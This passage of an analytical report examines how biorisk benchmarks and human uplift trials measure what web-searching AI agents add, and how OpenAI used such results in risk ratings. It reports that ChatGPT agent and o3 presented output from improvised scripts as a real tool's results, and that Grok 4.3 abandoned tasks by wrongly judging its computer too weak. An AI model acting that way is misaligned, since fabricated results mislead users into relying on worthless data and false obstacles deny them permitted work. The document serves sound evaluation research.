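| Search that returns only irrelevant documents | 32% |
| Search with leaked answers blocked | 42% |
| Unrestricted search | 45% |

The loss is 40 − 32 = 8 points, the gain from legitimate retrieval is 42 − 32 = 10, and the gain from leaked answers is 45 − 42 = 3. The two gains minus the loss equal the 5-point difference between unrestricted search and the closed-book run. If a model loses more when it finds nothing useful than it does in ordinary browsing, this method overstates the loss and the legitimate gain by the same amount. This error doesn't affect the gain from leaked answers, which is calculated without the run that scored 32, but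 that gain is only as accurate as the blocklist.

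## What help from a searching agent do question-and-answer tests miss?

A test writer can prevent lookups by asking only about information that isn't online. The score then measures what a model can work out for itself, but leaves out much of the help a searching agent gives its user.

### Questions that search does not answer

TroubleshootingBench, which Wallace and colleagues built from unpublished laboratory protocols, is the most fully described test of this kind. Experts submitted more than 100 protocols and wrote three questions about each. For each question, they introduced a mistake into a step and described the result. The mistakes are in physical steps that people usually learn by practice, such as preparing a tissue sample. After a round of expert checks, the team kept 52 protocols, with 156 questions.

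Only a third of those questions count towards the score. Twelve independent experts, all with doctorates and at least a year of laboratory work, answered one question per protocol, and models answer the same 52. Wallace and colleagues set the threshold at the 80th-percentile expert, which is roughly the third-best score among twelve people. Scores based on so few questions are imprecise, with a 95% margin of error of about 14 points either way for a model that gets half of them right.

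Because the questions and protocols are unpublished, a model can't find an answer key or a correct version of a protocol to compare against. It can still read about similar procedures, as a real user's model would.

Results are harder for outsiders to interpret when the test questions are private. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* gives the example of a private 33-question test in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4. Readers can't tell whether its questions test knowledge of facts or something harder. Publishing one example question would help a great deal and keep most of the benefits of secrecy.

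A more serious objection is that a test measures little of what search adds if its questions were chosen because search doesn't answer them. If a user's project raises 100 problems and the literature answers 60 of them, such a test would leave out problems like those 60, which are the ones search could help with.

| Problems | Number | Model solves without search | Model solves with search |
|---|---|---|---|
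| Answered in the literature | 60 | 30 | 54 |
| Not answered in the literature | 40 | 12 | 14 |
| All | 100 | 42 | 68 |

Search raises the model's success rate on the whole project by 26 points. On a test of only the 40 unanswered problems, it raises the model's score by 5 points, from 30% to 35%.

TroubleshootingBench and the Virology Capabilities Test are designed to measure practical know-how, which is widely thought to be what holds novices back. Defenders of these tests can argue that a person with a search engine could solve many of the other problems without the model. This argument is weaker when an answer is spread over a dozen papers, because a novice with a search engine may fail to assemble it while an agent succeeds.

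### What a single short answer cannot show

An agent can help its user in at least six ways that a mark for one short answer doesn't capture:

- It can gather scattered sources and combine them.
- It can find an obscure paper, which may be useful to the user well beyond the question asked.
- It can handle several steps in one request, such as the background, the design of an experiment and the procedure.
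- It can plan. In a test, the person who wrote the questions has already decided what needs to be asked.
- It can check its own work, or fail to.
- It can save time. A correct answer earns the same mark whether the user would have needed five minutes or five weeks to find it.

The 2025 assessment of ChatGPT agent is some of the best published evidence on the help that question-and-answer tests miss. OpenAI reports that SecureBio's testers rated the agent above o3 only on tasks that benefit from combining sources. The testers manually gave the agent selected questions to find out whether it could answer ones that o3 couldn't. They used hard questions, which o3 had answered correctly in at most three of ten runs, and control questions, which o3 always got right.

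| Test | Hard questions | Control questions | Result for ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 15 | 10 | Like o3, failed the hard questions and answered the controls |
| Two private tests on pathogens and molecular biology | 5 each | 5 each | Worse than o3 |
| World-Class Biology | 10 | None listed | 4 correct, against an average of 1.5 for o3 |

World-Class Biology is SecureBio's test of expertise that only a few scientists have. It has 70 open-ended questions, and SecureBio chose ten that depend on searching the literature.

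A result of 4 out of 10 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 12% to 74%. It is still unlikely to be pure chance, because if o3's true average is 1.5 out of 10, it would get four or more right in a single attempt at most about 5% of the time.

SecureBio's selection of questions weakens the comparison. A question that o3 gets right 40% of the time would still count as hard in 38% of ten-run trials by chance. If SecureBio took the 1.5 average from the same runs it used to pick the questions, o3's true average is probably higher. The selection also leaves out questions that o3 answers correctly and the agent might get wrong, so the result can't be extended to the other 60. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of search, because ChatGPT agent can run code and had different training.

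The contrast with the virology questions is more informative. SecureBio picked both sets of hard questions because o3 failed them, but the agent correctly answered four of the ten that depend on the literature and none of the 15 on virology. If the type of question made no difference, the chance of all four correct answers falling among those ten would be under 2%. The tests also differ in format, which may explain part of the gap. Even so, a developer who had used only the virology test would have concluded that the agent was no more capable than o3.

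The poor results on the two private tests may have come from a change in how the agent worked rather than from the biology. During that part of the testing, the agent stopped running long chains of searches and began answering after a single step of reasoning, which usually took about 15 seconds. SecureBio was testing through the ordinary chat interface, and the product had apparently changed. A tester who recorded only the answers might have blamed the drop on the questions.

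### Experts who used the agent for hours

Two SecureBio virologists found other kinds of help when they spent about ten hours questioning the agent. Its citations and links were more accurate than those of earlier models, which made obscure publications easier to reach. It was also better at "stacked" requests, in which the user asks for several related parts of a project at once.

The testers also found that when the agent couldn't install a biological design program, it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the program's real results. O3 had done the same after similar failures. A set of questions would be unlikely to reveal this behaviour. It makes the agent less helpful, however much biology it knows, because a user who didn't notice the substitution would continue with worthless data.

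OpenAI separately asked seven experts in biosafety and biosecurity to spend three to five hours each with the helpful-only version. They rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 on a scale of 1 to 10. It came close to a subject expert on questions about knowledge and procedures. It did worse on tasks that required it to operate tools, because its responses were sometimes incomplete and technical faults interfered.

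The experts thought the agent could do days of research in minutes. They expected it to most benefit graduate students and researchers moving from another field, who already have laboratory experience and judgement. An undergraduate would still need both, though the experts worried about a resourceful, persistent novice. They also found errors that could set back a user with some experience by months and cost thousands of dollars.

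A percentage score doesn't fully reflect how much those errors matter. Suppose an agent saves its user two days on every question, but each error the user doesn't notice wastes 60 days. If one answer in 30 contains such an error, the user saves no time overall. An agent with that error rate would score about 97% on a question-and-answer test, which most readers would take as a sign of great danger.

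The review is also limited, because it relies on seven experts' opinions of how much the agent would help others. An expert can spot a wrong detail and ignore it, so 7.7 may be too high an estimate of a novice's success. The experts also had only a few hours, and a determined user with more time might learn to get more out of the agent.

In another exercise, experts from Signature Science, a company that works on national security, tested whether the model could help design new biological threats. The model summarised the published literature well, but the experts found no significant gain over existing resources in designing threats that would be new, feasible and dangerous. This fits SecureBio's finding that the agent's advantage over o3 was in bringing together published material.

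### Right answers and gains over ordinary sources

Epoch AI argues that poor scores on question-and-answer tests in general are reassuring but good scores are ambiguous, because the tests almost never reflect the complications of real work. Written tests also can't measure what it calls somatic tacit knowledge, the physical skill that comes from doing experiments. A model can name the right technique without making its user any better at it. Sceptics about AI-enabled weapons consider the need for this skill a major obstacle, along with access to a well-equipped laboratory.

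Epoch AI thinks the sceptics may be overstating the first point. Virologists don't seem to rank physical skill well above the other obstacles, and some tacit knowledge can be put into words. Many people already have access to suitable laboratories. These replies weaken the case against using question sets as evidence of risk, but the questions still don't measure uplift.

In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models*, a paper from two consultancies, Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025) object that existing tests check almost exclusively whether answers are right, not whether the model does better than traditional sources of information. They add that the tests fail to connect the stages of a threat, ignore differences in attackers' abilities, and leave out non-biological obstacles.

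They also question the use of harmless stand-ins for dangerous organisms. There may be less public guidance on laboratory work with a tightly controlled pathogen than with a common laboratory species, but more public information about its history as a weapon. A model's performance on the harmless species may therefore be higher or lower than its performance on the dangerous one. The problem is greater for a searching agent, since what it can retrieve depends on what people have published about each organism.

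Ackerman and colleagues' own set of 1,010 open-ended prompts is meant to address these problems. They define uplift as how far a model outperforms another information tool, so they aimed for prompts that traditional search tools can't answer. For browsing agents, this filter differs importantly from TroubleshootingBench's restriction to unpublished material. That restriction would exclude a prompt whose answer is spread across a dozen published papers, but Ackerman and colleagues' set could include it if a person with an ordinary search tool couldn't put the answer together.

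In a pilot, 15 experts rated 942 of one model's answers on five scales:

| Scale | What the expert judged |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Whether the answer is correct |
| Completeness | Whether it covers everything the task needs |
| Novelty | How far it goes beyond existing knowledge |
| Likelihood of acceptance | Whether an ordinary user would accept it or look elsewhere |
| Safety | How much danger it would pose if it were public |

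The fourth scale accounts for the user, unlike a mark for a correct answer, but it still relies on an expert's guess about what someone else would do. The definition has a similar limit, since a model can outperform a search engine without making its user any more able to do the task.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) shows how much the choice of test can affect the conclusion. Because scores on OpenAI's long-form biorisk questions are saturated, it describes the information gain as large and close to the maximum at the earliest stage of a threat, when an attacker is forming ideas. It describes the measured gain across the whole process, from idea to attack, as low and uncertain, with no steady rise from one model to the next. The first finding is limited, however, because a saturated score doesn't account for what a person could have found without the model.

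### Why developers keep using question sets

Question sets are cheap and easy to repeat. Software can mark thousands of multiple-choice answers in minutes, whereas each expert in Ackerman and colleagues' pilot had to rate 200 to 400 long answers. Epoch AI points out that question sets are also the only evaluations with results that are easy to compare over time and between companies. By its count, they made up about 40% of Anthropic's biorisk evaluations, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

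They are most useful for ruling an ability out, which lets a developer save the expensive tests for stronger models.

For an agent that searches, however, the low score has to come from a run with browsing, because a low closed-book score can be falsely reassuring, as it would have been for the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance*. The tester should also use a helpful-only version of the model and check that it was really trying. The disrupted runs of ChatGPT agent don't meet these standards, so they can't rule anything out.

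### Tests in which the agent does the work

An alternative is to give an agent a task and the software to carry it out, then score what it produces. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026), from SecureBio and its collaborators, describes three such tasks, two of them with web search available. The paper argues that strong results on virology questions prove expert-level knowledge but don't show whether a model can use that knowledge in work with many steps.

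Eight models each attempted every task ten times. As a baseline, biologists with doctorates or equivalent experience spent 175 hours on the same tasks without AI help. Scores run from 0 to 1 and include partial credit.

| Task | Web search | Published methods | Experts' average | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designing pieces of DNA for a standard laboratory method | No | Yes | 0.33 | 1.00 |
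| Programming a laboratory robot | Yes | Yes | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| A dual-use design problem | Yes | No | 0.22 | 0.78 |

Every model that attempted a task beat the median expert on it. The models did worst on the task that had web search but no published method, and very well on the one without search. This suggests that web access matters less than whether the model can draw on established methods, either from memory or from a web page. But the tasks also differ in difficulty, so measuring what search contributed would require running the same task with and without it.

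The experts' scores probably understate their biological skill. Liu and colleagues had them write code for work they would normally do by hand or with dedicated software, and some lost marks through programming errors. A model's higher score is therefore weaker evidence of biological skill than the table suggests.

The team also tried the robot task in a real laboratory, using a standard commercial kit. A person described the set-up to OpenAI's o4-mini, ran the code it wrote, and passed back any error messages. All three attempts worked, a higher success rate than in the simulation. Liu and colleagues suspect that the model had often failed to check its code in the simulation, although it had the software to do so. Merely having a person report the errors may have made the difference, and a test of an agent working alone doesn't measure that help.

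SecureBio's other test, *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues, 2026), covers a longer chain of work. It divides a protein design project into one planning task and eight practical steps, all with web search. The agent has to choose and operate specialised biological AI tools as well as consult the literature. Seven of the 15 models refused every task. Because Cai and colleagues tested released models, the results don't show how much helpful-only versions of those seven could do.

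Eleven experts attempted three of the nine tasks, with one to four hours for each task. They could search the web but had to block AI-generated results, which now appear in ordinary searches and would have spoiled the comparison.

| Task | Experts | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning the project | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Operating a design tool | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| Choosing among the results | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.92 |

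The models' clearest advantage was in planning, which question-and-answer tests mostly leave out. However, a language model marked the plans against a list of necessary steps and details, a method that may favour long, thorough answers over the brief plan an expert might write for a colleague.

Good results on single steps don't add up to a finished project. Gemini 3 Pro achieved a perfect score in 71% of its attempts at the eight practical steps, and Claude Sonnet 4 in 69%. Cai and colleagues suggest estimating success on the whole project by multiplying the rates for the steps. Gemini 3 Pro succeeded every time on four of the steps, so only its rates for the other four reduce the result:

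0.3 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 2.7%

The estimate for Claude Sonnet 4 is zero because it never got a perfect score on one of the steps. Gemini 3 Pro was the only model to succeed at least once on all eight.

The 2.7% figure is for an agent that gets one attempt at each step and must get everything exactly right. If the agent instead makes ten independent attempts at each step, and its user can always recognise a correct result, the chance of completing all eight steps rises to about 94%. Few novices could recognise every correct result, so neither figure is a realistic estimate of uplift. The difference between them shows how much depends on the user's ability to check the agent's work, which neither kind of test measures.

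The multiplication also relies on each step coming with the correct answers to the earlier ones, so the agent never has to notice or recover from its own mistakes. An agent working through the whole project might do worse because it would have to, or better if a partly correct result were enough to continue.

Having a search tool doesn't mean that a model uses it. OpenAI's gpt-oss scored higher than any other model on a step that involves collecting facts from the literature, but its transcripts contain little or no tool use. Cai and colleagues suspect that it was reproducing facts from its training data. Other models stopped before doing any work. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 0.43 on planning, or 0.87 excluding the runs in which it stopped early. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* finds this kind of fragility in agent tests, where a small change to the prompt, the surrounding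 software or the token limit can reverse a result.

RAND, a public policy research organisation, tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026). RAND first used 61 questions to test whether seven agents with web search could choose the right biological software. Many scored around 80% when a question only described what the software should do. Scores fell to between about 30% and 70% when the question described a realistic project instead, and the drop remained after allowing for refusals. The two sets contain different questions, so the added context may not be the only cause of the drop.

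In the second part, the agents had to operate two of these programs in simplified demonstrations. Most could, but not every time. Extra biological detail in the instructions didn't reliably help, and in one case the agents did worse with more detail. Lee and colleagues did no laboratory work and didn't assess whether the resulting designs would work, so the scores measure only whether an agent can run the software.

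The agents were free to search the web, but searching contributed very little because the files supplied with each program already contained nearly everything they needed. Lee and colleagues thought that further searching could even distract the agents. As with TroubleshootingBench, the design of the task limited how much search could add.

Many of the failures came from one small mistake in otherwise sensible work. Grok 4.3 often abandoned a task because it wrongly assessed its computer as too weak, despite instructions to the contrary. Lee and colleagues expect that a user could have corrected this with a brief reply, even without knowing the software. An agent working alone can therefore score well below what it would achieve with help from an attentive beginner.

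## Do trials with people find the uplift that test scores suggest?

The most direct way to measure uplift is to have people attempt a task with and without an AI model. An uplift trial does this in four steps:

1. The researchers choose a task and a rule for scoring it, and ideally register both before they start.
2. They assign participants to two groups at random, so that skill, education and motivation are likely to be similar in both.
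3. One group works with the internet only. The other has the internet and an AI model.
4. Markers who don't know which group produced a piece of work score it.

Three details of a trial's set-up can change the result. The first is whether the AI can search the web, as many users' models can. The second is whether it refuses dangerous requests, since a trial with refusals measures the safeguards as well as the model's ability. The third is whether the internet-only group gets AI help by accident, because search engines now often show AI-written answers above the results. OpenAI compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic with those available in 2023. If the internet-only group reads AI answers, it has more help than either baseline includes, and the measured uplift will be too low.

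Two trials published in February 2026 tested novices. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues) had them do laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues) gave them problems to solve at a computer. Anthropic has run smaller trials in which experts wrote plans.

| Trial | Could the AI search? | Did the researchers remove safeguards? | Did the control group get AI answers from its search engine? |
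|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues, laboratory work | Not stated | Partly: they switched off the safety classifiers | No, the team blocked them |
| Zhang and colleagues, computer-based problems | Yes, through Gemini Deep Research | No | No, participants used Google's "Web" tab, which leaves them out |
| Anthropic, creative biology | Yes | Yes, with a helpful-only model | Not stated |
| Anthropic, virology protocols | Not stated | Yes, with a helpful-only model | Not stated |

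Safety classifiers screen requests and replies but are separate from the model, so the model can still refuse when the classifiers are off. Hong and colleagues don't describe their models as helpful-only.

### Novices in the laboratory

Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, ran the laboratory trial in the summer of 2025. It recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. The 77 people in the AI group could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 could use only the internet.

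All participants began with four hours of training in how to use AI models, and then worked without human help. The instructions gave only the goal of each task, so participants had to find a procedure themselves and choose the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus, which together model the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The study also included a preliminary task on measuring small volumes of liquid and a later one on measuring RNA.

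The preregistered main outcome was the share of people who completed all three core tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) did so, compared with five in the internet-only group (6.6%).

| Task | Internet only | With AI | Ratio | 95% interval for the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 77.6% | 81.8% | 1.05 | 0.89 to 1.25 |
| Growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 | 0.97 to 1.62 |
| Assembling DNA | 18.4% | 15.6% | 0.85 | 0.42 to 1.69 |
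| Producing a virus | 11.8% | 18.2% | 1.54 | 0.72 to 3.29 |
| Measuring RNA | 6.6% | 10.4% | 1.58 | 0.57 to 4.43 |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |

The success rates in the table for four of the individual tasks were derived from the differences and ratios that Hong and colleagues published. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

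Growing cells was the task that came closest to showing uplift. The AI group succeeded about six days sooner on average, and among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 79.7% succeeded with AI and 62.5% without. That difference is statistically significant by the usual standard. However, the team tested several tasks without adjusting for the number of comparisons, so one result could have reached significance by chance.

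The AI group also got further within the tasks. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 intermediate steps, and the AI group had the higher completion rate at 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be. Anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already passed the first four, so an early lead shows up again at each later step.

### Why the trial leaves a modest gain open

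So few people finished that one more success in the AI group would have made the counts equal. The interval for the core tasks runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to AI multiplying it by more than two and a half.

The team had planned for much higher success rates. Its pilot work suggested that 18.8% of the internet-only group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish, and about 75 people per group would have been enough to detect that difference. In the trial itself, 6.6% of the internet-only group finished, and the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a rise from that rate to about 12%.

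A standard approximation gives the number of people needed to detect a smaller gain. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise from p₁ to p₂ with a one-sided test, each group needs about this many:

(1.645 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

If AI multiplied the success rate by 1.4, the rate would rise from 6.6% to 9.2%. A trial would need about 1,300 people per group to detect that increase, roughly 17 times as many as took part.

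Hong and colleagues therefore also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes both 1 (no effect) and 2 (a doubling), so the trial doesn't show a gain but doesn't rule one out either. An average gain per task of more than about 2.6 times is unlikely. The team chose this analysis after the trial, when it knew that few people had finished, so the estimate deserves less weight than a planned one.

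Multiplying the per-task gain of 1.4 across three tasks gives about 2.7, but the gain on the whole sequence would be smaller because the same people tended to succeed repeatedly. The multiplication assumes that success on one task is unrelated to success on the next. If that were true of assembling DNA and producing a virus, fewer than two of the 76 internet-only participants would have managed both, but at least five did.

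Other features of the trial limit what we can infer from it about a real attempt. Participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the tasks into one project, and each of these would make success harder. But a determined person could take longer than eight weeks and get better at using AI. The models are also more than a year old. Participants got access to GPT-5 only in the last weeks of the trial, and nobody seems to have published a comparable laboratory result for 2026 models.

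### Novices at a computer

Zhang and colleagues, from Scale AI and SecureBio, found a much larger effect. In the first part of their trial, ten people, mostly with backgrounds in the humanities and social sciences, answered written biology questions over two months, alternating between working with AI and with the internet only. In the second part, the team assigned 47 people with technical backgrounds and programming experience to one of these conditions for longer computer-based tasks.

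The paper reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy slightly more than tripled, from about 5% to just over 17%. The table gives four of the results.

| Test | Novices, internet only | Novices with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| ABC-Bench, designing pieces of DNA | 16.7% | 77.8% |
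| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% |

The first row shows how novices do on the Virology Capabilities Test with and without a model, which developers' expert baselines leave out. With AI, the novices also beat the experts' average of 22.2%. But they had up to 90 minutes for each question, while the experts had 15 to 30, so the comparison favours the novices.

The low scores without AI may partly reflect a lack of effort. Most of the people answering written questions earned an hourly wage with no bonus for correct answers, and they could stop once they felt they were making no progress. Zhang and colleagues argue that this gave participants little reason to cheat. It also gave them little reason to persist with a question that looked hopeless, which would widen the gap between scores with and without AI if people without AI felt that way more often.

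Search-time contamination can affect people as well as models. A few participants found questions from Humanity's Last Exam and LAB-Bench online. The team stopped collecting data for Humanity's Last Exam early and asked participants not to look at the LAB-Bench answers.

Long-Form Virology is the exception to the general pattern, because the AI group did no better than the other group. Both groups received the published paper on which the task is based, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this turned a literature search into an exercise in interpreting the paper. If so, finding the right source may be a large part of the help that AI gives elsewhere. But this is one task with about 15 participants, and the team accidentally left out part of the instructions. The participants also had technical backgrounds, unlike those who answered the written questions.

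The safeguards seem to have made little difference. Of the participants who used AI, 89.6% gave no indication of trouble bypassing the safeguards.

### Trials in which people write plans

Anthropic tested people with far more training when it assessed Claude Opus 4.6. In its creative biology trial, 20 molecular biologists with doctorates had up to 20 hours over three days to write a report on a new biological workflow. Those who had the model scored about twice as high as those who had only the internet. But the expert graders didn't broadly judge any plan to be highly creative or likely to succeed, so a doubled score can mean an improvement from a poor plan to a mediocre one.

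The AI group and the control group in this trial could both search the web, and no group had the model without search. The trial therefore can't show how much of the model's help came from its searches and how much came from what it already knew.

In Anthropic's other trial, experts had to write a detailed protocol for reconstructing a challenging virus. The consultancy Deloitte designed the task and the scoring rubric, which counts up to 18 critical failures. The results below are for the groups that had a model.

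| Model | Average score | Average critical failures | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.50 | 8.4 | 2 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.61 | 5.6 | 4 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.52 | 6.6 | 3 days |

Anthropic reports that groups with a model made significantly fewer critical failures than groups without one. The three models are harder to compare because their groups had different time limits, and the results follow the same order as the time allowed. The group with the newest model ranked second on both measures and had the second-longest time limit.

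Anthropic has also run trials in which novices planned how to acquire a biological weapon. Zhang and colleagues report that the trials for Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 found notable uplift, which contributed to Anthropic's decision to put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4. They give no scores and don't say whether the model could search or refused requests, or whether the control group saw AI answers. They describe earlier uplift studies in general as very small, some with 8 to 10 participants.

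The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also includes human studies. Hong and colleagues cite it among the few earlier studies of hands-on laboratory work, which they describe as small pilots, brief studies, or both. They don't repeat its figures or its search and refusal settings.

### Did question scores predict the results?

The measured gain shrinks as the task moves from answering questions to working at a bench.

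| Outcome | Result with AI, relative to internet only |
|---|---|
| Novices' scores on the Virology Capabilities Test | 5.4 times |
| Novices' scores on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 4.0 times |
| Experts' plans for new biological workflows | About 2 times |
| Novices' success on a typical laboratory task | 1.4 times (0.74 to 2.62) |
| Novices' completion of the core laboratory sequence | 0.8 times (0.24 to 2.62) |

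Both novice trials used the leading models of mid-2025, so better models don't explain the difference between their results. The trials also differed in their participants and safeguards, so the type of task may not account for the whole gap.

One likely reason for the gap is that a novice can copy a model's answer on a written test, but in a laboratory has to carry out the model's advice and notice when it is wrong. Participants in both laboratory groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model. This fits Epoch AI's point that written tests can't measure physical skill, which a video can at least demonstrate.

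Scores on test questions had suggested that AI would help more in the laboratory than it did. OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, as METR (2026) notes in a post about the trial. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virology experts and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) to forecast the outcome beforehand. They predicted that 12% of the internet-only group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Both figures were too high, and the AI group's completion rate was not double that of the internet-only group.

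The mismatch between test scores and trial results is clearest for DNA assembly. Hong and colleagues chose models partly for their scores on a test of this kind of work, yet it was the only individual task on which the AI group did worse. In the chat logs, the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, which helps explain the result. Participants with AI submitted their first request for materials sooner, but they didn't request the correct ones any sooner. On the cell-growing task, the only one with enough successes to check, heavier AI use didn't predict success.

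Models' own scores did not consistently predict how well novices would do with AI, even on written work. On SecureBio's Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, Zhang and colleagues report 49.2% for models alone but 25.3% for novices with AI, who evidently failed to elicit the models' best answers or overruled good ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, novices with AI scored 27.8%, higher than the best model alone (21.1%).

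Anthropic's results suggest the same thing, though less clearly. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 scored almost the same on the Virology Capabilities Test, at 47.7% and 48.3%, but the protocols that experts wrote with them scored 0.61 and 0.52. The Opus 4.5 group had an extra day, which could explain its higher score.

A model's high score on test questions is therefore good evidence that it will help novices answer similar questions, but weaker evidence that it will help people write a sound plan. The one large trial of laboratory work suggests that these scores exaggerate the benefit there, but its results are too imprecise to show by how much.

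### A trial that would isolate search

None of these trials can show how much of a user's gain comes from the model's ability to search. That would take three groups, all with ordinary internet access:

- people with the internet only
- people who also have a model with its search tool switched off
- people who also have the same model with its search tool switched on

The gain from the model's own knowledge and reasoning would be the search-off group's success rate minus the internet-only group's, and the gain from its searches would be the search-on group's rate minus the search-off group's. Suppose the internet-only, search-off and search-on groups succeed 20%, 40% and 45% of the time. By the formula used above, detecting the 20-point gain from knowledge and reasoning would take about 60 people per group, but detecting the 5-point gain from searches would take about 1,200 per group. A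 trial the size of Hong and colleagues' would probably miss the 5-point gain.

Researchers could use fewer people if each participant worked on many tasks and rotated through all three conditions, much as the ten people in Zhang and colleagues' trial alternated between two. This design removes most of the variation between people, but it suits written questions better than laboratory work, because someone who has learned to grow cells in the first condition will still know how in the second.

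Both AI groups have to use the same model, and the researchers should fix its version for the whole trial. New models became available partway through both novice trials.

All three groups would need a search engine without AI answers. Otherwise, people in the search-off group could read another model's summary of web pages, which would give them a searching AI. They could still find pages themselves and paste them into the model. The researchers should probably allow this, since a real user could do it, and record how often it happens. The search-on group's lead over the search-off group would then measure what the model's searching adds to the person's own.

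The choice of tasks matters as much as the choice of groups. The best tasks would be new, draw on scattered published work, and have no answer key online.

Nobody appears to have published a trial with these three groups. Cost is one likely reason. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), a test of which biology questions models refuse, describes uplift studies as expensive, slow and ethically constrained. A computer-based trial would avoid the cost of a laboratory, and Zhang and colleagues' trial already contains two of the three groups. Their design would need a third group, and a single model whose search tool the researchers can turn on and off in place of Deep Research.

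## How do developers use browsing results when they decide how risky a model is?

Developers have to set a model's risk level without a trial that isolates what search adds, so they rely on scores on test questions, experts' opinions and comparisons with earlier models. OpenAI made two such decisions in 2025 about models that can search the web. It rated deep research Medium in February and treated ChatGPT agent as High in July. OpenAI considered browsing results in both decisions but did not treat them as decisive.

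### Deep research and the Medium rating

In February 2025, OpenAI's safety framework had four risk levels: Low, Medium, High and Critical. OpenAI could release a model only if it was at Medium or below with its safeguards in place, so Medium was the highest rating that allowed a launch. The decision took three steps:

1. Testers ran the evaluations during training and again before launch, on versions of the model with and without the final safety training. To find its best performance they varied the settings, including whether it could browse.
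2. They compared the results with "indicators", which link test results to possible risk levels.
3. If a result reached or approached a threshold, an internal Safety Advisory Group studied the evidence further before choosing the level.

The group chose a Medium rating for biology because deep research could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. A High rating would have required that it meaningfully help novices. Several tests suggested that OpenAI's models were "on the cusp" of doing so, and the company expected them to cross that threshold soon.

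Browsing probably didn't determine the rating, because most of the biology scores with browsing were within only a few points of the closed-book scores.

In hacking, the model fell short of the High threshold even when OpenAI counted solutions the model had looked up, so contamination couldn't affect the rating. That reasoning only works when a score is far from the threshold. In biology, the model was already near it, so a few points gained from leaked answers or lost to a strict blocklist could affect the rating.

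Searching also created risks that biology questions couldn't measure. One outside tester used deep research to find the communication channels of a group with a history of promoting violence. OpenAI tested further for selected risks before offering the product beyond its Pro subscribers.

### ChatGPT agent and the High rating

By July 2025 a High rating no longer ruled out a launch, because OpenAI's April 2025 framework allowed one with sufficient safeguards. This made it easier for OpenAI to be cautious, since it could still release a model whose risk it had overrated by adding some safeguards.

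OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High without definitive evidence, because it was a small improvement on models already close to the threshold. The browsing results were mixed:

- On the long-form biorisk questions, the agent and o3 with browsing both scored above 20%, roughly the experts' level, at every stage of creating a threat.
- On the tacit-knowledge test, browsing helped somewhat.
- On ProtocolQA, the agent with browsing beat every other model but not the median expert.
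- On the virology questions, the agent with browsing did no better than earlier models.

The agent's clearest lead over o3 was on SecureBio's literature questions, where searching helps. This suggests that search had made the agent more useful to an attacker, but OpenAI doesn't single out that result as the basis for the agent's rating. OpenAI had rated o3 below High, even though o3 with browsing had also reached the experts' level on the long-form questions. The different ratings therefore reflect a judgement about accumulated progress more than a jump in any score.

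Where contamination was a concern, OpenAI plotted only runs without browsing. This affected the hacking results more than the biology results, most of which included the agent with its browser. OpenAI rated the agent below High for cybersecurity based on runs without browsing, even though the product can always browse. Five months earlier, it had published hacking scores both with and without browsing and used the inflated browsing scores as an upper limit. Outsiders can't repeat that check for the agent without its hacking score with browsing.

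A developer can still report whether browsing helped when its chart shows only runs without browsing. OpenAI also charted only such runs for PaperBench, a test of replicating AI research papers, but it added that browsing gave no benefit even though the papers' code was online. It made no such statement about the agent's hacking exercises.

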